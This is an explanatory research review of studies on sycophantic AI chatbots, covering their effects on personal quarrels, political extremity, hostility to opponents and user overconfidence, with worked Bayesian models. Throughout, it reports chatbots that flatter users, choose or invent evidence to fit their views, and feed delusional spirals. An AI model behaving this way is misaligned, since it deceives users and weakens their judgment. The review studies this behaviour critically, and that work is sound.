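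The two teams asked about different things, which may be part of the answer. Affirmation might make people more lenient towards themselves without changing their opinion of the other person.

But the difference in comparison groups probably matters more. Cheng's critical AI spent eight rounds arguing that the user had behaved badly, while Ibrahim's neutral AI took no side. If criticism changes people's minds and affirmation mostly leaves them as they were, Cheng's comparison would produce a large difference and Ibrahim's almost none. The certainty ratings from the three-week trial fit this explanation, since the ratings for the affirming AI differed only from those for the challenging one.

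In the experiment with 391 people, however, participants said the affirming AI gave them more certainty than the neutral AI did, by 0.39 SD. The question was about confidence and clarity over what to do next, so affirmation may encourage people to go ahead with what they were already planning, even if it doesn't change their view of who was at fault. If someone was planning to send an angry message, that could be enough to make the quarrel worse.

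A single experiment could separate these explanations. It would assign people in a current quarrel to an affirming AI, a neutral AI, a critical AI or no AI. It would ask them before and afterwards about their own conduct and the other person's, and check a few weeks later whether anyone had apologized. Neither team's experiments did all of this. Until one does, the most reasonable reading is that an affirming AI usually fails to correct people, and less often gives them a new reason to be angry. How much harm the missing correction does depends on whether they would otherwise have been corrected.

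### Friends who agree

This question came up in an exchange of letters in *Science* in July 2026. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University accepts that Cheng's experiments show affirmation making people less willing to put things right, but questions how to interpret them. In a passage that Simanaitis quotes, Meng argues that highly rated online comments may not reflect how people talk to each other in real life, and that "humans are also likely to behave sycophantically".

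In reply to the letter, Cheng and colleagues say the right human comparison depends on the role people expect an AI to play. They chose people with no stake in the dispute because many users see AI as a neutral outsider. They agree that people close to the user may respond differently, but write that whether AI would differ more or less from friends than from strangers "remains an open question".

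For *From Content to Strategy*, Wan and Hwang (2026) interviewed 26 people aged 19 to 30, most of them Chinese, who had used AI to decide how to handle conversations with others. Most said that friends and family tended to back them without question, whereas they saw AI as a neutral third party. One participant, who had hoped for an objective view of a problem with a man, said, "With female friends, they'll almost always take your side."

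Some users said that talking to an AI helped them with a family conflict. One woman had lost all her money in a scam while living away from home, and felt that her parents blamed her for it. The AI suggested that they had spoken out of worry. She later explained her feelings to them, and the tension eased. A blind man's parents kept him from his grandfather's funeral, and he was heartbroken because he thought they saw him as a burden. The AI suggested that they might have feared for his safety in a crowd and worried that the grief would overwhelm him. He said that this brought him closer to his family. In both cases, the AI raised the other side's point of view, which Cheng's affirming AI rarely did.

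These stories show that ordinary assistants can calm a quarrel, but not how often they do. Wan and Hwang specifically recruited people who used AI for this purpose, and about half of the interviewees saw little or no effect on their relationships. A few thought that the AI's tendency to avoid conflict might hide deeper problems. Comments from Cheng's participants also suggest that people can't easily tell whether an adviser is neutral.

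Research on friendship suggests that affirmation from people can be harmful too. Psychologists call it co-rumination when two friends repeatedly discuss the same problem and dwell on how bad it feels. Amanda Rose, who introduced the term in 2002, and two colleagues later followed 813 schoolchildren for six months. Both girls and boys who co-ruminated more grew closer to their friends, but only the girls also became more depressed and anxious.

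Venting anger doesn't tend to work well either. In a 2002 experiment, Brad Bushman had some students hit a punching bag after someone insulted their writing. Those who thought about the person who insulted them while hitting the bag ended up angrier and more aggressive than students who sat quietly. If talking to an AI about Lee works the same way, Dana would be better off saying nothing to anyone, an option Cheng's experiments didn't test. But hitting a bag is not much like a conversation, in which Dana might also calm down or think of something she had missed.

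If friends affirm people about as much as AI does, replacing a friend with an AI may change little about the quarrel itself, but it could change how long Dana keeps going over it. One of Wan and Hwang's interviewees pointed out that people get impatient when someone repeats the same complaint, whereas "AI would never get impatient". A friend's boredom is an effective limit on co-rumination that an assistant lacks. But the people in Ibrahim's experiment felt they had talked enough after one affirming chat, so some users may stop sooner than they would have with a friend.

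A friend's support also brings benefits that an AI's may not. Ibrahim and colleagues note that feeling understood by other people is generally associated with better relationships and more intellectual humility, but their trial found neither benefit from feeling understood by an affirming AI. When a friend takes Dana's side, their friendship at least grows stronger, and the friend may know Lee well enough to step in later.

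AI's effect on people's social skills could matter more than the outcome of any one quarrel. Stanford (2026) quotes Cheng as worrying that people "will lose the skills" they need for difficult social situations. Some of Wan and Hwang's interviewees instead said they had learned from AI how to acknowledge the other person's good intentions before raising a complaint. Those who found it most helpful tended to use it less over time, partly because they could now manage on their own. Three weeks is too short to test either possibility, and the people who learn most from AI may be those who, like some of these interviewees, went to it for an objective answer.

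## What chatbots do to political opinions and to feelings about opponents

If an assistant tells Dana that she was right about the wifi password, the result matters mainly to her and Lee. But it could add to issue polarization if it agrees with her that the city should cap rents, and to affective polarization if it agrees that the party opposing the cap has sold out tenants like her. Researchers have directly tested whether affirmation makes opinions more extreme, but most experiments on dislike of opponents have used chatbots that argued with their users or spoke for the other side.

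### An AI that agrees about policy

The main evidence on opinions comes from Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, who ran three experiments with 3,285 people. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short discussion with GPT-4o, as described by Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. Each participant got one of four versions:

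- a sycophantic chatbot, with instructions to validate and affirm the participant's view of gun control
- a disagreeable chatbot, with instructions to question that view and open the participant up to others
- an unprompted chatbot, which discussed gun control without any instructions from the researchers
- a control chatbot, which talked about owning cats and dogs

Participants rated their support for gun control, and how certain they were, before and after the chat. The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people, using GPT-5 and three other topics (abortion, immigration and universal healthcare).

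*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the sycophantic chatbot increased the extremity of people's opinions by 2.68 percentage points and their certainty by 4.04. The disagreeable chatbot reduced extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group. "Sycophantic" here means affirming, as in Ibrahim's experiments.

Unlike Cheng's live chat, this experiment had a control group, and comparisons with it show that the two kinds of chatbot moved people by similar amounts in opposite directions. So on political issues, an affirming AI can itself move people, rather than just fail to correct them.

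The changes are small, though. If extremity means distance from the middle of a 100-point scale, and everyone on both sides had one such chat, the gap between the sides would grow by about 5 points. Participants gave their ratings around a single brief conversation, so it is unclear whether a second chat would add as much as the first or whether the change would last even a few days.

The third experiment tested why affirming chatbots change people's opinions. Its 1,183 participants talked to GPT-5, Claude or Gemini. Some of the affirming and disagreeable chatbots supplied facts about the topic, while others only validated or disagreed. When the chatbots gave facts, people who talked to the affirming one ended up with more extreme opinions than people who talked to the disagreeable one. Iyer reports no such difference between the chatbots that gave no facts. Validation did make the conversations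 more enjoyable.

This suggests that people's opinions shift because they hear new reasons for what they already think, which is how persuasive arguments theory explains shifts in like-minded groups. It also fits a much larger study of deliberate persuasion, in which nearly 77,000 people discussed more than 700 political topics with 19 models. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* reports that dense factual claims shifted opinions whether or not the claims were accurate. An affirming assistant could shift Dana's opinion without saying anything false, by describing the cities where rent caps kept tenants in their homes and leaving out the ones where builders stopped building.

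Participants saw the affirming chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss with ChatGPT an economic misconception they held, and found that perceived bias weakened its ability to change their minds. If users outside the laboratory also take disagreement for bias, a chatbot that argues back may lose some influence that an agreeable one would keep. The loss is not total, however, because the disagreeable chatbots still moved people towards the middle.

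### The chatbot without instructions

Few people use a chatbot told to affirm their politics, so the unprompted version is closest to ordinary use. It did not make people's opinions significantly more extreme, although Rathje and colleagues had predicted that it would. This reassuring result is the most important one in the preprint for judging effects on a whole society.

It also shows that models affirm users more on some subjects than on others. GPT-4o rarely criticized people who asked for advice in Cheng's study, but it apparently was not sycophantic about gun control. One likely reason is that its training data contains many arguments for both sides of gun control, but none for the other person in a user's personal dispute.

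This result should be treated with some caution, because an experiment of this size could have missed a small change and because participants in a short chat reveal much less about themselves than regular users do. In research described by Penn State, models mirrored users' political views more when they could accurately infer those views from the conversation. If Dana has told an assistant about her rent, her landlord and her vote, it might answer her question about rent caps differently than it would in a first conversation.

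### Do chatbots pull partisans towards the centre?

Some people expect ordinary chatbots to reduce polarization. On 28 March 2026 John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times published an analysis headlined "Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite". According to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026), it drew on the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of American voters. James Rosen-Birch, who criticized the analysis in UnHerd (2026), describes the method roughly as follows:

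1. Burn-Murdoch had AI models play the part of users. He told half of them what to believe, based on the survey data, and left the rest without such instructions.
2. These simulated users discussed political subjects with mainstream chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok.
3. He calculated each user's new opinion as a weighted average, with 80% of the weight on the original opinion and 20% on the chatbot's response.

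The chatbots moved simulated partisans away from the extremes. Burn-Murdoch classed Grok as centre-right and the other three as centre-left.

Rosen-Birch objects that the 20% has no good basis. Burn-Murdoch cited the large persuasion study, but the models in that study were meant to persuade people, which ordinary assistants usually aren't. He also objects that a simulated user may not change its mind as a person would, and that the analysis leaves out sycophancy.

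The averaging is a problem because it builds in much of the result. Suppose that on a scale from 0 to 10, supporters of a rent cap are at 8 and opponents at 2. If a chatbot gives everyone an answer at 5, the formula moves the two groups to 7.4 and 2.6, and the gap shrinks from 6 points to 4.8. If it leans towards each user's view, giving supporters a 7 and opponents a 3, the gap still shrinks, to 5.6. The gap can grow only if the chatbot's answers are more extreme than the users' own opinions. Under the formula, a chatbot that agreed exactly with each user would have no effect, but the experiments by Rathje and colleagues suggest that it could make people more extreme by giving them new arguments. The informative part of the analysis is therefore how much the chatbots' answers varied from user to user.

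In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek play five kinds of American, from a populist right-wing activist to an anti-establishment progressive. In January and February 2026, these personas discussed immigration, elections and vaccines with GPT-4o and Grok. They found that the chatbots moved towards the persona's original view in 60 to 90% of conversations, and did so most with the extreme personas. The chatbots also recommended different news sources to different personas and sometimes encouraged them to act on their views.

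This audit also simulated its users, so any objection to the Financial Times analysis on those grounds applies here too. The audit told its personas to win the chatbot over, which most people don't try to do, and relied on the personas to judge whether they had succeeded. A persona inclined to see agreement would have overstated how much the chatbot agreed.

Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that brief chats with AI moved potential voters in three countries towards the candidate they liked less. But this shows only what chatbots can do when used to persuade, and the Financial Times' 20% has the same limitation. The best human evidence on ordinary use still comes from the unprompted chatbot, which did not make people significantly more extreme. That result also doesn't confirm Burn-Murdoch's prediction that people will become more moderate.

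### Chatbots that argue with their users

Changing people's opinions and changing how they feel about opponents seem to require different things. Hruschka and Appel, in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, studied both in two experiments with 1,035 Americans in early 2025. Participants first gave their views on the war in Ukraine, the budget deficit, gun regulation and energy policy. They then talked with GPT-4o-mini, which argued against their view on the issue they felt most strongly about.

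One version of the chatbot was blunt. Another hedged its claims, acknowledged the participant's view and asked questions about it, a style the researchers call conversational receptiveness and active listening. A control group had a pleasant chat about firefighters. (The first experiment also included a receptive version that did not ask the extra questions, and it did not make people significantly warmer than the control chat did.)

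Across the two experiments combined, the blunt chatbot and the good listener made opinions less extreme than the control chat did, by 0.28 and 0.27 SD respectively, with no detectable difference between them. The manner of arguing did clearly affect feelings towards "a person who would disagree" on the issue. On the feeling thermometer, participants who had talked to the good listener became warmer by 0.23 SD compared with the control group and by 0.55 SD compared with those who had the blunt chatbot. These figures imply that the blunt chatbot left people colder towards opponents than the control chat, which was about firefighters. On a second measure, which asked how selfish, mean or intelligent such a person is, the blunt chatbot did no apparent harm.

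The same arguments can bring Dana's opinion closer to her opponents' while making her like those opponents either more or less. An AI can also make people feel heard without telling them they are right, as the good listener did. People who talked to it became more willing to admit they might be mistaken about the issue, and more willing than the blunt chatbot's users to talk to a human who disagreed with them.

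A chatbot that speaks for the other side can have a similar effect. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026), Democrats asked a chatbot playing a typical Republican how Republicans think about environmental policy. Afterwards they rated Republicans at 29 degrees on the thermometer, compared with 17 among Democrats who had debated cats versus dogs with a chatbot or played Space Invaders. In another experiment, members of both parties chose between a real conversation with an opponent and three minutes of thinking about their own death. Of those who had first discussed immigration for five minutes with a chatbot from the other side, 67% chose the conversation, compared with 61% of the control group.

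Participants seem to have become warmer mostly because they learned something. Democrats had greatly underestimated how much Republicans care about buying green products, and participants whose beliefs became more accurate also tended to become warmer. An assistant that only affirms Dana would not change her beliefs about the other party.

In a further experiment, the advantage in warmth over the control group fell from 0.46 SD immediately after the chat to 0.05 SD a week later, which was not statistically significant. Hruschka and Appel measured feelings only straight after the conversation, so the effects they found may have been just as brief. If the effect of one conversation with an imaginary Republican wears off within a week, the effect of one conversation with an AI that disparages Republicans may wear off too.

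Arguing with users might also backfire. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 336 Americans discuss the defence budget with a chatbot that favoured cutting it, favoured raising it, or was neutral. They report that some people held their original views more strongly when the chatbot's values clashed with their own. Of 35 conservatives who talked to the chatbot that favoured cuts, 12 moved towards higher spending.

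This is weak evidence of entrenchment. With the neutral chatbot, 9 of 35 conservatives also moved towards higher spending, a difference of only three people. The researchers write that 8 of the 12 chose a lower figure for defence and wanted more money for areas such as healthcare or infrastructure, so it is hard to count them as entrenched. They say that over half of liberals resisted the chatbot that favoured higher spending, but almost all of these kept their original view. Only 11% moved towards lower spending, compared with 13% of liberals who had the neutral chatbot. The study grouped people by ideology, so it doesn't show whether those with the most extreme views are the most likely to become entrenched.

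### An AI that takes the user's political side

*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing how an agreeing AI affects feelings about opponents. In September 2025, 1,983 American partisans wrote their position on an issue they cared about and had up to four exchanges about it with GPT-4.1. The chatbot presented itself as a member of either their own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with them.

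The researchers used conversations with an agreeing member of the person's own party as the baseline, because most political talk is like that. Beforehand, people felt an average of 47.5 points warmer towards their own party than towards the other. Compared with the baseline, this gap was 5.3 points smaller among people who talked to an agreeing opponent and 3.1 points smaller among those who talked to a disagreeing member of their own party. Talking to the agreeing opponent mainly made people warmer towards the other party, while talking to the disagreeing ally mainly made them cooler towards their own.

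People who talked to an agreeing ally therefore ended up more polarized than those who talked to the other chatbots. But the experiment had no neutral chatbot and no control group, so it can't show whether the agreeing ally made anyone more hostile. The agreeing ally may have had no effect while the other chatbots reduced hostility. After at least four weeks, the differences in warmth were no longer significant.

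Neither the chatbots that agreed nor those that disagreed had a detectable effect on how extreme people's own opinions were. This differs from what Rathje and colleagues found, perhaps because the chatbot had little chance to offer new arguments in four exchanges. Kim's result also shows that people's feelings about a party can change even when their opinions about policy don't.

An ordinary assistant doesn't claim to belong to a party, and agreement from a fellow partisan probably feels different from agreement from something that seems neutral. The experiment also tested agreement on issues, so a chatbot that said "I'm a Democrat too, and I agree about healthcare" was not saying that Republicans had harmed the user.

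### Endorsing a claim and affirming a grievance

Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026) reported on *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* and cited the Financial Times analysis as opposing evidence. Both could be right, because Burn-Murdoch looked at positions on political subjects, while Cheng's team looked at whether people had behaved well in a quarrel. A model can decline to endorse a political claim and still affirm the user's sense of having been wronged.

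Suppose Dana's assistant tells her that economists disagree about rent caps and sets out both cases fairly, then adds that she has every right to feel betrayed because politicians have ignored people like her for years. A researcher coding the reply's position on rent caps would place it in the centre. Dana's opinion on rent caps might stay the same or soften, while her dislike of the party she blames grows.

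The audit by Bisbee and colleagues contains a hint that models do this. After each session, the researchers asked the chatbot a few factual questions. GPT-4o almost always denied that vaccines do more harm than good, whichever persona it had been talking to. But when they asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in 2020, it explicitly said no in over 85% of its answers to centrist and liberal personas and in only about 60 to 70% of its answers to the populist right-wing one. It typically softened the answer by acknowledging "concerns" or "allegations" before saying investigations had found no evidence.

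Those concerns were partly a grievance, since the right-wing persona's instructions included the belief that people who worry about ballot integrity are treated unfairly. A chatbot can sympathize with that complaint without agreeing that any illegal votes were cast. But acknowledging someone's concerns is much weaker than telling them they have been wronged, and the researchers did not measure the two separately.

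Developers can also check answers about facts and policies more easily than expressions of sympathy. They can compare an answer about vaccines with the medical evidence, or ask a model about rent caps from both sides and see whether its answers match. Judging how much sympathy is too much for someone who feels betrayed is harder. Models could therefore become more balanced on policy while still affirming grievances as readily as before.

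This distinction would explain much of the apparent conflict in the evidence, but it doesn't establish that affirming political grievances is harmful. In the third experiment by Rathje and colleagues, validation without facts had no effect on opinions, and the same could be true of feelings. The good listener in Hruschka and Appel's experiments acknowledged people's views and left them warmer towards opponents. Perhaps Dana would calm down once her complaint was taken seriously. In the experiment Ibrahim's team ran on personal disputes, affirmation did not increase blame.

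Groups may be different, though. Dana has shared a kitchen with Lee, and he once drove her to hospital. Most of what she knows about the opposing party's supporters is second-hand, so she has fewer memories to weigh against an assistant's agreement that they don't care about her.

### What a direct test would need

No published experiment seems to have tested whether affirming a grievance against a group makes people more hostile towards that group. *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* proposes a long field experiment that would measure affective polarization. One group would use an AI that limits sycophantic mirroring and must present competing perspectives. The experiment could show whether less mirroring reduces affective polarization, but it would not isolate the effect of affirming grievances.

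A direct test would start with people who already feel wronged by a group, such as a party or a religious community, and ask them to describe what happened in their own words. It would then assign them at random to chatbots that differ in one respect at a time:

- one that affirms the grievance but takes no position on policy and offers no new facts
- one that endorses the person's policy position but says nothing about who wronged whom
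- one that acknowledges the person's feelings without giving a verdict
- one that neutrally describes several points of view
- one that talks about something unrelated

Comparing the affirming chatbot with the one that only acknowledges feelings would show whether agreeing with a user's grievance has an effect beyond that of sympathy. Comparing it with the unrelated chat would show whether affirmation makes people more hostile or just fails to make them less hostile. Researchers would also have to read the conversations, because a model instructed to affirm a grievance may include one-sided facts that support it.

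The study should measure blame and warmth towards the group, as well as opinions on policy, before the chat, straight afterwards and several weeks later. A behavioural measure would also help, such as whether participants agree to talk to a member of the group. Including participants who blame a small minority for their troubles would pose an ethical problem, since the experiment might make them more hostile to people who are already vulnerable. A careful team would probably restrict the study to large political parties and show everyone the other side's view at the end.

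It would also need many participants. Detecting a difference of 0.1 SD between two groups, with the usual 80% chance of success, takes almost 1,600 people in each group. Five groups would need about 7,800 people, roughly twice as many as Lira Luttges and colleagues recruited for all five of their studies. The study would have to recruit even more to allow for people who drop out before the last survey.

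## Whether users discount one-sided advice

The harm from affirmation depends partly on how seriously people take it. Someone whose aunt sides with her in every quarrel has probably learned not to read much into it. If users treat AI models the same way, affirmation could be very common and still have little effect on what they believe. Two theoretical papers give reasons to worry anyway, but a large experiment found that a sycophantic AI brought people with opposite inclinations closer together.

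### When agreement is evidence

Suppose Dana is 60% sure that a fair outsider would approve of what she did with the wifi password. She asks her assistant, and it approves. How much more confident this should make her depends on how likely the assistant was to approve if she was in the wrong.

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. To apply it, Dana first converts her 60% confidence to odds of 3 to 2, or 1.5. Each time the assistant agrees, she should multiply her odds by the chance that it would agree if she were right, divided by the chance that it would agree if she were wrong. If the assistant agrees whether or not she is right, this ratio is 1, and a user who knows this stays at 60% however often it agrees. But if Dana thinks agreement is three times as likely when she is right, her odds rise to 4.5 (82%) after one agreement, 13.5 (93%) after two and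 40.5 (98%) after three. If the assistant in fact agrees with everyone, all of that added confidence is unfounded.

Most assistants probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose one agrees with 90% of users who are right and 60% of those who are wrong, a ratio of 1.5. A single agreement should then raise Dana's confidence that she is right only from 60% to 69%. Disagreement, with a ratio of 10% to 40%, should lower it to 27%, so criticism from an agreeable adviser deserves much more weight than its praise.

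Multiplying the odds three times also assumes that the replies are independent, like the opinions of three outsiders who each looked into the matter. Three replies from one assistant that has heard one account are closer to a single reply repeated, so Dana learns little by asking again, even if the assistant is honest.

Discounting keeps Dana from becoming falsely certain, but it can't replace what a frank friend might have told her.

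### How an ideal reasoner can be misled

In early 2025 Eugene Torres, an accountant, began using a chatbot for office work, and within weeks he believed that he was trapped in a false universe. Cases like his prompted Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, to ask whether a chatbot could mislead even someone who reasons perfectly. They simulated conversations about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. Each round has four steps:

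1. The user states an opinion, choosing at random in proportion to her confidence. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot collects two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth.
3. It reports one of them. In an impartial reply, it picks one at random and reports it accurately. In a sycophantic reply, it reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion the user has just stated, even if it has to make something up.
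4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

The researchers varied the share of sycophantic replies from 0 to 100% and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each share. All users began 50% sure of the false answer, and the researchers counted how many became at least 99% sure of it. Hardly any did with an impartial chatbot, but half did when every reply was sycophantic. Even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, the rate was significantly higher than with the impartial chatbot.

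The simulated chatbot gives users evidence for whichever opinion they voice, without favoring either answer. An undecided user who happens to voice one opinion becomes more likely to voice it again. As this repeats, some users grow more confident in the truth and others in the falsehood. A population of identical, undecided people could therefore polarize on the issue, splitting into two confident camps.

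Chandra and colleagues' result depends on a simulated user who calculates perfectly but assumes every reply is impartial. They therefore also simulated an informed user, who knows how sycophantic replies work but not how often the chatbot gives them. She starts by treating every frequency as equally likely and updates her estimate from the replies she gets.

False certainty was much rarer among users who knew the chatbot might be sycophantic. It was still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic, but it declined at higher shares because constant flattery is easy to spot. The researchers also restricted the chatbot to true statements, so that it could select evidence but not invent it. This helped users who were unaware of sycophancy, though not completely. Informed users, however, were more vulnerable to selected truths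 than to inventions, probably because selection is harder to detect. The researchers compare this with a known result about courtrooms, in which a prosecutor can increase the number of convictions even if the judge knows the prosecutor's strategy.

In this model, knowing about sycophancy protects the user almost completely. A Bayesian user who begins at 50%, and whose assumptions about the chatbot are correct, has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever becoming 99% sure of something false. For the informed user, this limit applies to her average risk across all the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. An unaware user who is constantly flattered has a 50% risk. The remaining risk for informed users matters mainly because chatbots have so many users. Chandra and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief executive to point out that a tenth of a percent of a billion users is a million people.

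Real people may be much less protected. Torres came to suspect that his chatbot was flattering him, as did Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a major mathematical discovery, but both kept spiralling.

### Examples chosen to fit a guess

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) presents a simpler model, in which a user tells an AI their guess about how something works. An unbiased AI would reply with examples drawn from the world at large, but a sycophantic one replies with examples that fit the guess. The user treats each example as independent evidence and becomes more confident in the guess, although the AI would have given the same examples if the guess had been wrong.

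When Batista and Griffiths average over many such users, the share who favour each explanation stays the same. Individuals grow more certain, but the group gets no closer to the truth. A survey that recorded only which explanation people favoured would not show the rise in certainty.

The crucial assumption here is that users mistake selected examples for a fair sample. Batista and Griffiths don't model a user who knows that the AI chose an example to fit her guess, but their equations imply that the example wouldn't change her confidence. She would consider it equally likely to appear whether or not her guess is true, so the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule would be 1.

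They tested their account with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. The 557 participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers must be even. Most people's first guess in such puzzles is too narrow, such as "numbers that go up by two". Participants told a chatbot (GPT-5.1) their guess and how likely they thought it was to be correct, from 0 to 100. The chatbot gave them another sequence that followed the rule, and they guessed again, for three rounds in all. How the chatbot chose the sequences differed between groups.

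| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

Without special instructions, the chatbot had much the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. Participants who thought the rule was "numbers that go up by two" might see 8, 10, 12 and feel encouraged, whereas a random sequence would probably have shown them they were wrong. In a fifth group, whose chatbot was told to praise their thinking, 11.8% found the rule. Praise alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the default chatbot's poor result. The sequences people saw probably mattered more, much as facts mattered more than validation in the political experiment by Rathje and colleagues.

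The gap in confidence is large mainly because random sequences made people much less sure. The default chatbot raised confidence by only about 5 points, so it mostly failed to correct people, as Cheng's affirming AI may have done. The comparison is slightly uneven, because 16% of the random-sequence group dropped out before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of the group whose sequences fitted their guesses. Because nobody told participants how the chatbot chose its sequences, the experiment doesn't show whether knowing would have helped them.

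### Thirty decisions with and without AI

If users take one-sided advice at face value, people who lean in opposite directions should move further apart after consulting a sycophantic AI. Conlon and Schwardmann tested this with 1,500 Americans and the same 30 decisions they used to compare models. Participants chose how much of $3 to give a stranger, for example, or estimated a tax bill, usually with real money at stake. A few questions were hypothetical, such as whether to support a policy that would raise household incomes but cause 10% inflation.

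Each participant made ten of the decisions. For each, they first said which way they were leaning, for example towards sending "little or nothing" or "a substantial amount". They then went straight to the final decision, talked for up to four minutes to a chatbot resembling ChatGPT, or talked to a more sycophantic version. Everyone experienced all three conditions, in random order. The decisions without a chat show what people would have chosen without AI.

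The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning. Yet according to the October 2026 version of the paper, chatting with it narrowed the gap between people who had leaned towards a higher number and people who had leaned towards a lower one by 0.22 SD, or about a fifth of the gap without AI. The first group ended 0.11 SD lower than they would have without the chat, and the second ended 0.10 SD higher. The gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks, though not always significantly. Only one task, about how much people would pay for two bags of coffee, showed even marginal evidence of a widening gap.

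The more sycophantic chatbot largely removed this benefit, so people were not immune to sycophancy. But it did not detectably widen the gap between them. The gap was 0.03 SD smaller than without AI, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change, and the margin of error rules out an increase of more than about 0.04 SD.

Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 82.3% predicted that the sycophantic chatbot would increase the gap. Only 10% predicted that the gap would shrink by as much as it did. The paper acknowledges that the experts may have been more pessimistic because the survey had asked them about sycophancy just beforehand. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat a widespread expectation of harm as evidence of harm.

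Conlon and Schwardmann said in an earlier version of their paper that AI advice "depolarizes" choices, but they now say it makes them converge. The new wording suits this report better because the experiment studied choices such as how much to invest, and did not measure partisan opinions on real policies or dislike of opponents.

### A model of users who correct for bias

Conlon and Schwardmann use a mathematical model to explain how slanted advice could bring people's views closer together. Two users have different estimates of the best answer. The AI has imperfect evidence, the same for both users, and shifts its answer to each user towards that user's leaning. A user who expects this slant subtracts it, then takes a weighted average of the corrected answer and her own estimate.

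The change in the gap between the users is then

w × [2 × (actual slant − expected slant) − original gap],

where w is the weight they give to the AI. The following example uses a scale from 0 to 10. The users start at 7 and 3, the AI's evidence points to 5, and w is one half.

| Situation | High leaner | Low leaner | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Slant of 1, users expect 1 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
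| Slant of 1, users expect none | 6.5 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Slant of 3, users expect 1 | 7 | 3 | 4 |

If users judge the slant correctly, it does no harm. The AI tells one user 6 and the other 4, both work out that its evidence points to 5, and they meet at the midpoint. If the AI is much more sycophantic than they expect, the benefit disappears, roughly as it did with the more sycophantic chatbot.

In the third row of results, however, users who don't expect any slant still end up closer together, because the AI's answers of 6 and 4 are less extreme than their own estimates. The gap narrows unless the unexpected part of the slant is at least half the original gap. Convergence alone therefore doesn't prove that people discount sycophancy, since they may just have received moderately slanted advice that contained a lot of information.

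Other results support the information part of this explanation better than the discounting part. On tasks with a correct answer, people who used the ordinary chatbot were 0.12 SD more accurate, and convergence was stronger in conversations where the chatbot stated more facts. The evidence for discounting is that people who used AI at least weekly converged more than less frequent users, perhaps because they had learned to expect sycophancy. But regular users also found the conversations considerably more useful, so they may have converged more because they trusted the chatbot more.

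Arguments for the user's leaning also carried about as much weight as arguments against it, and possibly slightly more. This is consistent with the model, in which users subtract a fixed amount from the AI's answer. But if people reasoned as in Dana's example, criticism from an agreeable assistant should have counted for more than agreement.

### Why quarrels are harder

The experiment gave the AI a neutral description of the problem, which it lacks in a quarrel. Participants opened each chat with a ready-made message, which they could edit but changed in only about 14% of cases. People who leaned in opposite directions therefore usually gave the chatbot the same facts and differed only in their stated leaning. Dana and Lee, by contrast, give their assistants different facts.

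The model assumes that the AI has the same evidence for both users. Without that assumption, the users no longer converge. Suppose Dana and Lee each rate who was to blame for a dispute, from 0 (entirely Dana) to 10 (entirely Lee). Dana starts at 7 and Lee at 3. Each assistant has only its user's account, so it starts from that user's rating and shifts it by 1 in the user's favour, giving Dana an 8 and Lee a 2. If both users move halfway towards the rating they are given, they end at 7.5 and 2.5, further apart than before.

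If Dana knows that her assistant flatters by one point, she subtracts that point and gets 7, which is where she started. She may now feel that an independent judge has confirmed her view, when the assistant has only repeated it. She needs to correct for both the assistant's slant and what her own account omits. The second correction is harder because she may not have noticed what she left out.

An assistant can still draw on general knowledge about other people's quarrels, such as what tenants usually owe each other or how people tend to react when someone cuts off their internet. If it used this knowledge to ask what Lee would say, Dana might move towards him, as some of Wan and Hwang's interviewees moved towards their families.

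Estimating the slant is difficult as well, because it may vary by subject. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) models users who check surprising answers more often than expected ones. In the model, an AI that needs to look reliable does best to slant its answers towards what the user already thinks. The strength of the slant depends on how reliable the AI is on the subject compared with what its maker advertises. If this is right, someone who has learned from tax questions how far to trust an assistant may trust it too much about a flatmate. Dana also can't look up whether she was fair to Lee, as she could a tax rate.

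Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral tasks and others, which is some evidence that the benefit isn't limited to sums and forecasts. But none of these tasks involved a grievance, and they acknowledge that sycophancy may reinforce people's leanings more when identity is at stake. Their result seems most relevant to disputes that depend on outside facts, such as how much notice a landlord must give, and least relevant to disputes about who behaved badly.

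### When people know they have heard one side

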